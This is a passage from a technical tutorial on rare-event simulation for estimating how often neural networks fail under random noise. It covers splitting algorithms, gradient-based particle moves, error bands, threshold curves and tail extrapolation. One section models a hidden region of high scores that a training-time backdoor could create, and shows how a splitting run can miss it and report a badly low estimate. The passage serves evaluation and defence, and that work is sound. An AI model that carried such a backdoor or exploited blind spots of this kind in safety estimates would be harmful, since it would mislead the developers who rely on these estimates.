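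Computation is proportional to the number of moves, t, times the number of particles, N, so an analyst can double the moves without adding computation by halving the particles. Walter advises against using fewer than ten particles. He also found it particularly harmful to replace a particle with a copy of one of its own earlier copies, so he excludes those earlier copies when choosing what to copy. Webb and colleagues refresh the surviving particles as well as the copies to stop correlations from building up.

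Their sensitivity tests on the collision network, which led them to use ρ = 0.1, also compared 100, 250 and 1,000 moves per level. The number of moves made little difference with ρ = 0.1 but a large difference with ρ = 0.25 or 0.5. A run with ρ = 0.5 has over three times as many levels as one with ρ = 0.1, and so makes over three times as many moves in total. Too few total moves therefore can't alone explain its larger bias. The distance that particles travel between rounds of copying seems to matter more. In engineering problems, Zuev, Beck and colleagues likewise found in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) that any ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 was about equally efficient, although the idealised theory favours higher values.

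Webb and colleagues needed more moves to reach similar accuracy on small colour images than on handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many input values. They tried up to 2,000 moves on the colour images. Extra moves also made more difference for rarer failures. The estimates agreed with crude Monte Carlo wherever the two could be compared, but crude Monte Carlo could not estimate the probabilities of the rarest failures, where the number of moves matters most.

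### Using the gradient

Random steps in 784 dimensions are inefficient because almost none of their length points in the direction that raises the score. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, can find that direction with little computation by calculating the gradient of the score with respect to the input. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) presents a form of splitting that uses this gradient.

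They first had to change the levels. A hard level gives every input below it a weight of zero and every input above it a weight of one, so the weight has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a smooth penalty on the shortfall V(x) = max(0, −S(x)), which is how far an input is from being misclassified. At each stage the particles follow a density proportional to

$$f(x)\,e^{-\beta V(x)}.$$

At β = 0, this distribution is the input model. As β grows, inputs that are not failures lose weight, and in the limit only failures remain. At β = 2, for example, a misread 7 has a weight of 1, an image scoring −1 has a weight of 0.14, and an image scoring −3 has a weight of 0.002.

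The probability is still a product. Each increase from β to β′ contributes a factor equal to the average of exp(−(β′ − β)V) over the current particles, which is no longer the chance of passing a particular score. The algorithm then keeps each particle with a probability that falls as its shortfall V grows, and replaces the others with copies of survivors. It chooses each β′ so that the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted particles that would be about as informative, stays at a set fraction of N. Fractions between 80% and 95% worked well. Once enough particles are failures, the last factor is the fraction of particles that fail.

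The gradient enters when the algorithm moves the particles. In the simpler version, called Langevin sampling, a particle that hasn't yet failed gets the proposal

$$x' = x - h\,x + h\beta\,\nabla S(x) + \sqrt{2h}\;w,$$

where h sets the step size. The second term pulls the particle back towards typical Gaussian noise, the third pushes it towards a higher score, and the last is random. A Metropolis–Hastings step then corrects for the push, so that it speeds up exploration without changing the distribution. The other version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gives the particle a random momentum and follows its path for several gradient steps before deciding whether to accept the end point.

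Tit and colleagues counted each gradient as two calls to the network. On a linear problem with p = 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods had a modest advantage that disappeared as the number of calls grew. At p = 10⁻¹², they were clearly better at every number of calls. On handwritten digits with uniform noise of up to 0.15 per pixel, Webb and colleagues' black-box splitting needed at least 500 moves per level to reach the reference value, while the Hamiltonian version needed ten and varied much less between runs. The saving in computation is smaller than 50-fold, because a gradient takes more computation than an ordinary call and one Hamiltonian move can use several gradients. Langevin moves did slightly better than Hamiltonian ones and came close to the reference value with five per level.

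The same researchers also ran their algorithm with ordinary random moves instead of gradient moves. This version gave low estimates on digits when it made few moves, and it did badly on the linear problem with p = 10⁻¹², so most of the improvement came from the gradient rather than from the smooth levels. On ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, black-box splitting returned zero even with its largest settings, while the gradient methods gave positive estimates. The reference value for the digits came from a long run of the Hamiltonian version itself, so it was not an independent ground truth. But the black-box methods also approached that value as they made more moves, which makes a shared error less likely.

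Gradient moves can also work with hard levels. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) describes paths that bounce off the boundary. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to a language model's internal activations. They use only the gradient of the input model and reject any move below the level. For a Gaussian input model, this is almost the same as the Gaussian proposal, because for small steps, dividing by √(1 + s²) has the same effect as the term −hx with h = s²/2. Their input model has heavier tails, so they need the gradient to calculate the pull toward more probable inputs. In their tuning tests, the best random-walk settings typically had about twice the error score of the best Langevin settings, despite making twice as many moves.

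*Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling* (Chakraborty, Harris and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of the whole population to set the direction and size of each particle's steps, then uses the resulting samples to design an importance-sampling distribution. *SCARCE* keeps ordinary Markov chain moves but learns the score from labelled failures and non-failures. Several groups instead train normalizing flows, which are networks that transform simple random noise into a distribution whose density they can calculate. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows, and *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) fits a mixture of Gaussians first and refines it with a flow. These flow-based methods are forms of importance sampling, so they avoid correlated copies, but their estimates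 can be badly wrong if the learned distribution misses some of the failures.

### Separate failure regions

Splitting fails most seriously when the inputs above a level form separate regions. For example, a network might misread a noisy 7 as a 1 or as a 9. At low levels, particles can move between images that are closer to being misread as a 1 and images that are closer to being misread as a 9. At higher levels, every path between the two groups may pass through images that score too low, and the algorithm rejects any small step into this gap. The Gaussian proposal can in theory jump across, so a long enough chain would still reach both groups, but in hundreds of dimensions that could take impractically long.

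Suppose the two groups separate at a score of −2, which one noisy image in a hundred exceeds. Of the images above that score, 99.9% lean towards 1, and a ten-millionth of this group are failures. The other 0.1% lean towards 9, and a tenth of that group are failures. The true failure probability is then about 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the 9s. If 100 independent particles reach this level, there is a 90% chance that none of them leans towards 9. The run will then return about 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too low. If one particle does lean towards 9, its copies will replace the other particles and the estimate will be about 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too high.

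Following the gradient doesn't solve this, because it moves a particle uphill within its own group. With smooth levels, some particles can cross the gap while β is small, but crossing becomes harder as β grows. Using more particles helps, since 10,000 would almost certainly include some of the 9s. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines nested levels with adaptive importance sampling to handle failures in several regions. *SCARCE* identifies disconnected regions as a weakness of hand-made scores, but a score learned from known failures may not lead particles to regions those failures don't cover.

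The basic check is to repeat the run from new starting samples and compare the spread of the estimates with the spread the theoretical formula predicts. A much wider spread means the particles aren't mixing well. Close agreement is weaker evidence, because in the example there is more than a one-in-three chance that ten runs of 100 particles would all miss the 9s. If nine runs gave 10⁻⁹ and one gave 10⁻⁵, discarding the high estimate as an outlier would be a mistake, because only that run reached the main source of failures.

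Another check is to keep doubling the number of moves until the estimate stops changing. This detects particles that move too slowly within a region, but it won't reveal a region they can't reach.

Analysts can also compare splitting with crude Monte Carlo at a threshold low enough for both. Here the two estimates would agree at −2, even though the splitting run had missed the 9s and its estimate would be far too low at 0. But a million crude samples would include about 10,000 images scoring above −2, about ten of which would lean towards 9. Comparing the leading wrong classes of those 10,000 images with those of the splitting run's particles could reveal the missing group.

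## One run gives the probability at every threshold

The run on the noisy 7 with ρ = 0.1 gave an estimate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the probability of a score above 0. It also gave estimates of p(t), the probability of a score above t, at each intermediate level. These were 0.1 at t = −3.6, 0.01 at −2.4, 0.001 at −1.3 and 0.0001 at −0.4. An analyst who later wants the probability of a near miss above −1.3 can use the estimate of 0.001 without another run.

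This works because the algorithm uses the threshold only to decide when to stop. A run with threshold 0 does exactly what a run with threshold −1.3 would do until it passes −1.3, so its estimate of the probability at −1.3 is just as good.

The last-particle algorithm gives an estimate at every threshold on the way, and not only at a few levels. Write M(γ) for the number of particles it has replaced at levels up to γ. Then

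$$\hat p(\gamma) = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{M(\gamma)}.$$

*Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (Walter, 2014) treats the count M(γ) as a function of the threshold γ. At the target threshold, M(γ) is the K of the earlier formula. The earlier results for K hold for M(γ) at every threshold up to the target. In an ideal run, the estimate at each of these thresholds is therefore unbiased, and the same variance formula applies with p(γ) in place of p.

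### Drawing the curve

The estimate changes only where γ passes a level, so it is a step function of γ. The curve can be drawn by plotting the m-th level on the horizontal axis against (1 − 1/N)ᵐ on a logarithmic vertical axis. Every step then has the same height, and the steps are closer together where the probability falls faster. With N = 1,000, each step lowers the estimate by 0.1%, and a run that reaches 10⁻⁶ has about 13,800 steps, so the curve looks smooth.

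A run with ρ = 0.1 has few levels, but its particles can be used to estimate the probability at thresholds between them. Suppose that 450 of the thousand particles refreshed above −2.4 score above −1.9. The estimate of p(−1.9) is then 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045.

Lestang, Ragone and colleagues (2017) build the curve from weights in *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms*. In the last-particle algorithm, a particle removed at step j gets the weight (1 − 1/N)^(j−1)/N, and each of the N particles left at the end gets p̂/N. The weights add up to 1, and the estimate at γ is the total weight of all particles, removed or remaining, that score above γ. Below the target, this gives the same staircase. It also extends the curve slightly past the target. For example, if half the final particles score above 0.3, then p(0.3) is about half of p(0). This extension is crude Monte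 Carlo within the final population, and with 1,000 particles it is useful until the probability has fallen by about another factor of ten.

Lestang and colleagues study physical quantities, such as the drag on an object in a turbulent flow. They convert each probability into a return time, the average wait for an event of that size, as hydrologists do for floods. For a network that receives a million independent queries a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a return time of about 2.7 years.

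Several independent runs can be combined into one probability curve. In the ideal case, the levels from K runs of N particles each, sorted into a single list, behave like the levels of one run with KN particles. Walter uses this in *Moving Particles* to spread the algorithm over many processors. The merged estimate at γ is (1 − 1/(KN)) raised to the total number of replacements up to γ across all runs. It is valid only up to the lowest level at which any run stopped.

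### The error band

The approximate 95% interval for a final estimate also applies at every threshold on the way to it. Its width comes from the Poisson count M(γ), whose variance equals its mean, and on a logarithmic scale it forms the band

$$\log \hat p(\gamma) \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{-\log \hat p(\gamma)}{N}}.$$

With N = 1,000 and p̂ = 10⁻⁶, −log p̂ is 13.8 and √(−log p̂ / N) is 0.118. The band is therefore ±0.23 on the logarithm, which puts the probability between about 0.79 and 1.26 times the estimate. With ρ = 0.1 and the same number of particles, the variance formula for adaptive levels gives a wider band, from about 0.63 to 1.58 times the estimate.

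The next table shows one last-particle run with 1,000 particles, from common events to rare ones. At 40 moves per replacement, the run takes about 553,000 network calls to reach a probability of 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the relative standard error that crude Monte Carlo would have with the same number of calls.

| Probability | Replacements so far | 95% band, as multiples of the estimate | Standard error, splitting | Standard error, crude Monte Carlo |
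|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 2,300 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 10⁻³ | 6,900 | 0.85 to 1.18 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,200 | 0.83 to 1.21 | 9.6% | 13% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 11,500 | 0.81 to 1.23 | 11% | 43% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13,800 | 0.79 to 1.26 | 12% | 134% |

Crude Monte Carlo is better for the part of the curve where the probability is above about 2 × 10⁻⁴. An analyst who needs an accurate estimate of the whole curve can use crude Monte Carlo for that part and splitting for the rest.

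The band holds for each threshold separately. The chance that the true curve leaves it somewhere is greater than 5%, because there are many thresholds where it could do so. Huber and Schott (2011), in *Random construction of interpolating sets for high dimensional integration*, prove a bound that covers the whole curve at once. They call the result an "omnithermal approximation" because they needed the normalising constant of a model of magnetism at every temperature. Their algorithm produces the same kind of Poisson process as splitting, so the bound applies here too. For N = 1,000 and a curve that ends at 10⁻⁶, it implies that, with at least 95% probability, the estimate is within a factor of 1.38 of the truth at every threshold. This factor is the same along the whole curve, so it is much wider than necessary near the top, where the separate bands are narrow.

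All these bands assume ideal refreshing, so they leave out errors from particles that mix badly or miss a failure region.

### Errors along the curve

An error made early in a run stays in every later estimate, because each estimate multiplies the ones before it by further factors. If a run happens to be 15% too high at 10⁻³, it will on average be about 15% too high from there on. Errors therefore build up towards the tail, and neighbouring points err in the same direction. For two thresholds γ₁ < γ₂, the correlation between the errors in log p̂ is about

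$$\sqrt{\frac{\log p(\gamma_1)}{\log p(\gamma_2)}}.$$

The correlation between the errors in two log-probability estimates from the same run is 0.91 for probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and 0.41 for 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁶. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence of accuracy, because thousands of points on it can all be 20% too high.

In the ideal case, the estimated drops in probability over separate stretches of the curve are independent, because the gaps between replacements in a Poisson process are independent. With N = 1,000, a fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ takes about 1,000 × log 10 ≈ 2,300 replacements. A Poisson count of 2,300 has a standard deviation of 48, so the logarithm of the fall has a relative standard error of about 2%. The fall itself has a standard error of about 5%, less than half that of the probability at either end.

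A developer may want to know how much rarer an event becomes when γ rises from −0.5 to 0. If the two thresholds are close together, the ratio of their estimates from one run is more accurate than either estimate alone, because the error they share cancels. Estimating the two probabilities in separate runs would lose this advantage.

In a real run, the stretches are only roughly independent. If most particles at 10⁻⁵ are near-copies of a few ancestors, their unusual features can also affect the next stretch.

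### Finding the threshold for a required probability

Sometimes the analyst is given the probability and has to find the threshold. Guyader and colleagues describe an example from DVD copy protection, where a player refuses to record a file if a detector's score indicates a watermark. In 1997 the standards group asked for at most one false alarm in 400 hours of operation. At one decision every ten seconds, that is a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per decision, and the manufacturer has to choose a threshold that meets it.

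The answer can be read straight off the curve, by going across from the required probability and down to the score. With the last-particle algorithm, the analyst can also fix the number of replacements in advance. For a required probability p, the algorithm makes

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\log p}{\log(1-1/N)} \right\rceil$$

replacements, with the brackets meaning rounding up, and the level at the last one, Lₘ, is the estimated threshold. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, m is 13,809. When the threshold is fixed, the number of replacements is random. Here the number is fixed and the threshold is random.

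Guyader and colleagues use the levels at replacement numbers N log(1/p) ± 1.96√(N log(1/p)), rounded outwards, as the ends of a 95% confidence interval. In the example these are the 13,585th and 14,046th levels, so the interval requires only about 240 replacements beyond m. It assumes only that the scores have a continuous distribution.

If an analyst who must keep the false-alarm rate below 10⁻⁶ uses Lₘ as the threshold, the true probability will be slightly above the requirement in about half of all runs. The upper end of the interval is safer. It is high enough to meet the requirement in about 97.5% of ideal runs, and the true probability there is typically about 8 × 10⁻⁷.

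A run locates the threshold for a given probability more precisely where the curve is steeper, because the same error in log p̂ produces a smaller error in γ. In the watermark test, Guyader and colleagues also estimated the threshold at which the probability is 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. The correct threshold is 0.95, and the spread of their estimates over 100 runs again matched the theory. With 100 particles, about 95% of estimates should fall between 0.945 and 0.955 according to the theory. With the same number of particles, the estimated probability at a fixed threshold of 0.95 is uncertain by a factor of about 2.6 in either direction.

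Parallel runs need one more step, because each run reaches a different level after a fixed number of replacements. Walter continues the runs until they all reach the highest level that any had reached by then, and then merges their lists. He also averages the levels Lₘ₋₁ and Lₘ to reduce the bias, though even without this the bias shrinks faster than the random error as N grows.

### Moving the threshold

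Lower thresholds need no further computation. A higher one requires more replacements, but the algorithm can continue from the final population if the analyst has saved it. Every particle in that population scores above the old threshold, as it would at the same point in a run with a higher target. With N = 1,000, continuing from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ takes about 6,900 more replacements, while a new run would take about 20,700. But a new run's errors are independent of those in the old one, so the analyst can compare the two runs or combine them into a more accurate curve. Continuing the old run keeps whatever error it had at 10⁻⁶.

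In importance sampling, by contrast, a sampling distribution designed for one threshold can give poor estimates at higher ones. *Uniformly Efficient Simulation for Extremes of Gaussian Random Fields* (Li and Xu, 2017) gives an example that estimates the probability that the largest of 100 independent standard normal numbers exceeds a threshold. It uses a sampling distribution designed for a threshold of 3, with 10,000 samples, both at 3 and at higher thresholds. At 3 the estimate was 0.126, which is correct to three digits. At 5 it was 1.35 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the true value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁵, and the size of the weights implies that this estimate came from a single sample. At 10 no sample exceeded the threshold, so the estimate was zero.

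This design does even worse at lower thresholds. It generates only cases in which the largest number exceeds 3, so it gives no information about cases in which that number is between 2 and 3. At a threshold of 2 it would still give 0.126, although the true probability is 0.90. Li and Xu prove that the weights are undefined whenever the event is larger than the one the distribution was built for.

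A sampling distribution that covers every input avoids undefined weights but can still give poor estimates. In the earlier example of a single standard normal input, samples centred on 5 suited a threshold of 5. To match the accuracy of crude Monte Carlo, the same sampling distribution needs about four times as many samples at a threshold of 2 and about 80,000 times as many at a threshold of 0. Most inputs above 0 lie close to it, where samples from this distribution are rare and have very large weights.

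Importance sampling can produce a whole curve if the analyst plans for one. Li and Xu propose drawing the design settings at random from a range, so that the samples cover all the events of interest, and they prove that the resulting estimates are efficient throughout that range. But the analyst has to choose the range beforehand, whereas a splitting run automatically covers every threshold below its target.

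### Two curves that look similar

Papers on robustness often plot failure probability against perturbation size, ε, with the threshold fixed at 0. Webb and colleagues did this for ten test images from each of two datasets. These plots show how failures become more common as the noise grows, while a threshold curve shows how the probability changes with the severity of the mistake under one kind of noise.

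One run gives the probability at every threshold, but each point on the perturbation curve needs a new splitting run because changing ε changes the input model. Particles from one noise level are almost useless at another. If ε doubles for a 28 × 28 image, only about one in 10²³⁶ of the new noisy images lies within the old limits. Tit and colleagues ran their test separately at each of four noise levels on handwritten digits.

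Unlike the points on a threshold curve, those on a perturbation curve come from separate runs with independent random errors, so when they line up, as they did for Webb and colleagues, the errors are probably small. Although p(γ) can never rise with γ, the failure probability doesn't have to rise with ε. If a small pocket of failures lies close to the clean image, a wider range of noise can hit it less often. Each run at a given ε yields a full threshold curve up to the target, so computing five points on a perturbation curve also produces five threshold curves.

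People also confuse the threshold curve with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the standard way to present a detector's performance. The ROC curve plots the fraction of real targets that the detector catches against the fraction of ordinary inputs that set it off, with one point per threshold. A splitting run with ordinary inputs as its input model estimates only the second fraction, the false-alarm rate. Estimating the first requires samples of the targets themselves, because a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁶ might catch 99% of them or 5%. Crude Monte Carlo is usually enough for this, since a detector worth using catches a sizeable share of its targets.

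## What the shape of the curve shows and hides

On a logarithmic probability scale, the steepness of the curve at a threshold γ is

$$s(\gamma) = -\frac{d\,\log p(\gamma)}{d\gamma}.$$

This slope, $s(\gamma)$, measures how much the failure probability depends on the analyst's choice of threshold γ. Raising γ by a small amount δ multiplies the probability by about $e^{-s(\gamma)\delta}$.

In the run on the noisy 7, the estimate fell from 10⁻⁴ at −0.4 to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ at 0, an average slope of log(1/0.24)/0.4, or about 3.6 per logit. At that slope, lowering the threshold by 0.1 raises the failure probability by 43%. A shift of 0.05 changes it by about 20%, as much as the standard error of the run. For misclassification, the threshold is fixed at 0, where the prediction changes. But if the threshold is a matter of judgement, such as the harm rating above which a response counts as dangerous, two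 reasonable people could choose different thresholds and get very different probabilities from the same steep curve.

The slope s also gives the average amount by which failing scores exceed the threshold γ, which is 1/s if s stays constant above γ. A slope of 3.6 gives an average excess of 0.28 logits, so most of the misread 7s are near ties. With a slope of 0.5, the average excess would be 2 logits, and the network would be making confident mistakes.

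A last-particle run estimates the slope between two thresholds as the number of replacements between them divided by N times the distance. In the ideal case, 400 replacements give the slope to within about 5%. For N = 1,000 and a slope of 3.6, 400 replacements cover 0.11 logits. Over much shorter intervals, the estimate is mostly noise, so small wiggles in the slope are not evidence of real changes.

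### The straight line for a linear score

A linear score under Gaussian noise gives a useful standard of comparison. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian values is itself Gaussian, so the score has a normal distribution with some mean μ and standard deviation τ. Then

$$p(\gamma) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\gamma-\mu}{\tau}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\Phi^{-1}(p(\gamma)) = \frac{\gamma-\mu}{\tau}.$$

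Plotting −Φ⁻¹(p) against γ gives a straight line with slope 1/τ that crosses zero at μ. For the linear classifier described earlier, the line's height at γ = 0 is r/σ, the distance to the decision boundary in units of the noise's standard deviation. Linear scores make good test problems because the exact answer is known. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* uses as a test the probability that two standard normal numbers add up to more than 9, which is about 10⁻¹⁰.

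On the ordinary logarithmic scale, the same case gives a curve that steepens, with a slope of about 3.4/τ where p = 10⁻³ and about 5/τ where p = 10⁻⁶. A steepening curve is therefore not a sign of anything unusual. For the noisy 7, the logarithmic slope rises from 1.9 to 3.6 over the run, but the values of −Φ⁻¹(p̂) are nearly linear in the threshold. At the five thresholds they are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.07, all within 0.12 of a straight line between the first and the last. The pixel noise in this example is uniform, but a weighted sum of hundreds of small uniform changes is close to Gaussian.

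When the plot of −Φ⁻¹(p) bends upward, high scores are rarer than a normal distribution would make them. Bounded noise eventually causes this because it gives the score a maximum, and the plot becomes vertical as γ approaches that maximum. When the plot flattens, high scores are more common than a normal distribution would make them. The score may rise faster than linearly far from the clean image, the noise may have heavy tails, or a second kind of failure may be becoming more likely than the first. These explanations can't be distinguished from the curve alone, but an analyst can compare the particles just before the bend with those just after it.

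A straight line is weak evidence that the score is simple. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, discusses a score equal to the product of two independent standard normal numbers. High scores come from two opposite regions, one where both numbers are large and positive and one where both are large and negative. For large γ,

$$p(\gamma) \approx \sqrt{2}\;\Phi\big(-\sqrt{2\gamma}\big).$$

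The plot of −Φ⁻¹(p) against γ flattens like a square root, and plotting it against √(2γ) instead gives an almost straight line, even though the failures lie in two separate regions. Extra failure regions at the same distance only multiply p by a constant, which barely changes −Φ⁻¹(p). For example, multiplying p = 10⁻⁶ by √2 lowers −Φ⁻¹(p) from 4.75 to 4.68.

### Changing the scale of the score

The square-root example works because, for any strictly increasing function h, h(S) exceeds h(γ) exactly when S exceeds γ. Replacing the score S with h(S) therefore leaves the probability of the event unchanged, as long as the threshold also changes from γ to h(γ). But the replacement divides the curve's slope by h′(γ), which can change the curve's shape.

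Suppose an analyst prefers probabilities to logits. For the noisy 7, the leading wrong class's share of the probability that it and the correct class receive together is 1/(1 + e^(−S)), an increasing function of the score. The run then gives the same estimates at these thresholds:

| Threshold in logits | Threshold as a share of probability | Estimated probability of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| −3.6 | 0.027 | 10⁻¹ |
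| −2.4 | 0.083 | 10⁻² |
| −1.3 | 0.214 | 10⁻³ |
| −0.4 | 0.401 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

A slope or bend in the logarithmic curve can be interpreted only together with the scale of the score. The curve steepens from the first interval to the last when the score is measured in logits, but its slope falls from 41 per unit to about 14 when the score is the share of probability. A reader who treats a flattening tail as a warning would therefore see one only in the second plot.

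The new score must be an increasing function of the old one. With ten classes, the wrong class's ordinary output probability does not meet this requirement, because it also depends on the other eight logits. For example, an image of a 7 could get a probability of 0.30 for "1" and 0.25 for "7", with the rest spread over the other digits. The image is misclassified, but with a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "1", it would not be counted as a failure.

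Rescaling only part of a score is riskier, because the failures can stay the same while the probability at every lower threshold changes. Breitung gives the example of a system that fails if u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4, where both are standard normal variables, and points out that many different scores describe these same failures. One is the larger of u₁ − 5 and −u₂ − 4. Multiplying the second term by five gives another. Both scores have p(0) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but p(−1) is 1.4 × 10⁻³ for the first and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the second. Below the failure threshold, the second score also ranks inputs differently, favouring those with a large u₁, although 99% of the failures come from u₂ < −4.

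### A small region with high scores

Suppose that nearly all inputs have scores from a normal distribution with mean −10 and standard deviation 1, but that one input in a million comes from a region where the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, could create a region like this. The probability curve is then

$$p(\gamma) = (1-10^{-6})\,\Phi(-\gamma-10) + 10^{-6}\,\Phi(-\gamma).$$

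| Threshold γ | True p(γ) | Slope s(γ) | −Φ⁻¹(p) | Common inputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 | 3.00 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| −6 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 | 3.99 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| −5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 | 4.70 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| −4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.006 | 4.75 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| −2 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 | 4.76 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.8 | 4.89 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 | 5.47 | 1.8 × 10⁻³³ |

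The true curve is almost indistinguishable from the curve for the common inputs until the probability falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Common inputs and inputs in the small region contribute equally at a threshold of −5.25. The curve then flattens near 10⁻⁶, because hardly any common inputs score above −5 and nearly all inputs in the small region score above −2. It falls again once the threshold reaches the scores of the inputs in the small region.

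The height of this plateau is the probability of the small region, and the analyst can read it from the curve without knowing what the region contains. The choice of threshold hardly matters on the plateau, since moving it from −4 to −2 lowers p by about 2%. An ideal last-particle run with 1,000 particles needs about 3,700 replacements to raise the level from −7 to −6, but only about 24 to raise it from −4 to −2.

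A plateau shows only that few inputs have scores in that range. The cause could be a separate region of inputs or a score that jumps when some condition is met. Examining the particles with scores above that range can distinguish the two, because inputs from a separate region should share some feature that the earlier particles lack.

Extending the common part of the curve to a threshold of 0 gives a failure probability of about 10⁻²³. The true value is 5 × 10⁻⁷, more than 10¹⁶ times higher. Measuring the curve more precisely above 10⁻⁴ would not have helped, because the small region contributes less than 1% of the probability in that range.

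### A smooth curve that misses the region

The plateau appears only if some particles enter the small region. With 1,000 initial particles, the chance that at least one starts there is about one in a thousand. With ideal refreshing this wouldn't matter, because the region contains 3% of the inputs above −6 and 78% of those above −5. But particles refreshed by small random moves may never reach it, as in the earlier example of the noisy 7s that lean towards 9.

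A run that misses the region follows the last column of the table. If it continues to 0, it makes about 53,000 replacements and returns an estimate near 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, with a 95% band from about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻²³. A run with a cut-off at 10⁻¹² would return zero. The curve has no plateau or bend, and on the −Φ⁻¹ scale it is exactly the straight line that a linear score would give. Repeating the run or adding moves would almost certainly not reveal the error.

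Crude Monte Carlo does better here. Three million independent samples have a 95% chance of including an input from the region, and that input's score, probably between −2 and 2, would be well above the next-highest score, near −5. The splitting run would need 2.1 million network calls at 40 moves per replacement, so the check is practical, though it wouldn't be for a region with probability 10⁻¹⁰.

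*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) measured how often splitting goes wrong on a milder problem devised by Breitung. The problem has two standard normal inputs, and the system fails if x₁ > 4 or x₂ > 5. The first condition accounts for 99% of the failures. Near the centre, however, the score rises ten times as fast with x₂ as with x₁. The score rises ten times more slowly with x₂ beyond x₂ = 2, and ten times faster with x₁ beyond x₁ = 3.5. By then most particles have already moved towards high x₂.

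In 77 of 100 runs with 500 samples per level and ρ = 0.1, subset simulation missed the main failure region and gave estimates that were much too low. The other 23 runs found the region and tended to overestimate the failure probability. The average over all 100 runs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, fairly close to the reference value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ from 10⁸ crude Monte Carlo samples, but hardly any individual run came near the reference value.

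In this problem, the shape of the curve would give little warning that an estimate is too low. The formula for the score implies that a run following only x₂ would underestimate the probability by just 5% at a threshold of −0.2, where the true value is 1.4 × 10⁻³, but by a factor of about a hundred at 0. The bend that separates the two curves is in the last tenth of a unit before the threshold.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO divide the input space into parts when the samples suggest it, and start a new run in each part. Inputs with lower scores are then not discarded just because inputs in other parts score higher. This makes missing a region less likely, but the method chooses the parts from the existing samples, so it may not help when a region contains none.

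### Extending the curve beyond the samples

When sampling down to the probability of interest would take too much compute, the alternative is to fit a formula to the sampled part of the curve and extend it. The simplest formula is the straight line for a linear score. Wu and Hilton use it as a baseline for rare outputs of language models. They measure how far a token's logit falls short of the highest logit on sampled prompts, fit a normal distribution to this gap, and calculate the probability that it falls to zero.

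Breitung gives an example where this fails even for a single random number. The number follows a standard normal distribution up to 3.5 and a Pareto distribution above that, so its tail falls only as a power of the value. Only about one value in 4,300 exceeds 3.5, so a sample of a thousand will usually look normally distributed. The chance of exceeding 7.2 is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas under a normal distribution it would be 3 × 10⁻¹³.

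Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests fitting only the tail. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws, once shifted and scaled, follows one of three families of distributions. One has a tail that falls as a power of the value, one has a fixed maximum, and the third, the Gumbel family, has an exponential tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the Gumbel family in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict language model failures at a much larger scale than they had tested.

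Their method starts from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a response sampled for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this probability $p_E$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p_E),$$

so that an elicitation probability of 1% becomes −1.53 and one of 50% becomes 0.37. They then assume that the tail of the curve is a straight line on the logarithmic scale:

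$$\log P(\psi > \gamma) \approx b - a\gamma.$$

The slope s(γ) is then the constant a. A least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the test set gives a and b. The score that one query in n exceeds is (b + log n)/a, which is then converted back into an elicitation probability.

For example, suppose that one query in a thousand has an elicitation probability above 1%, and that the fitted slope is 3. Extending the line from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 raises the score by log(100)/3 = 1.54, which raises the elicitation probability from 1% to 37%. With a slope of 2 the probability would rise to 63%, and with a slope of 4 to 23%. Ten points can't determine the slope much more precisely than to within about a third, so the forecasts vary a good deal depending on which queries are in the test set.

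Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel family partly by analogy with scaling laws for training. They compare picking the worst of n queries to taking n steps of optimisation, and training loss tends to follow a power law in the amount of optimisation. The choice of score also affects the shape of the tail, because taking the logarithm of a quantity with a Pareto tail gives an exponential tail. We therefore need to test empirically whether the tail is straight for this particular score.

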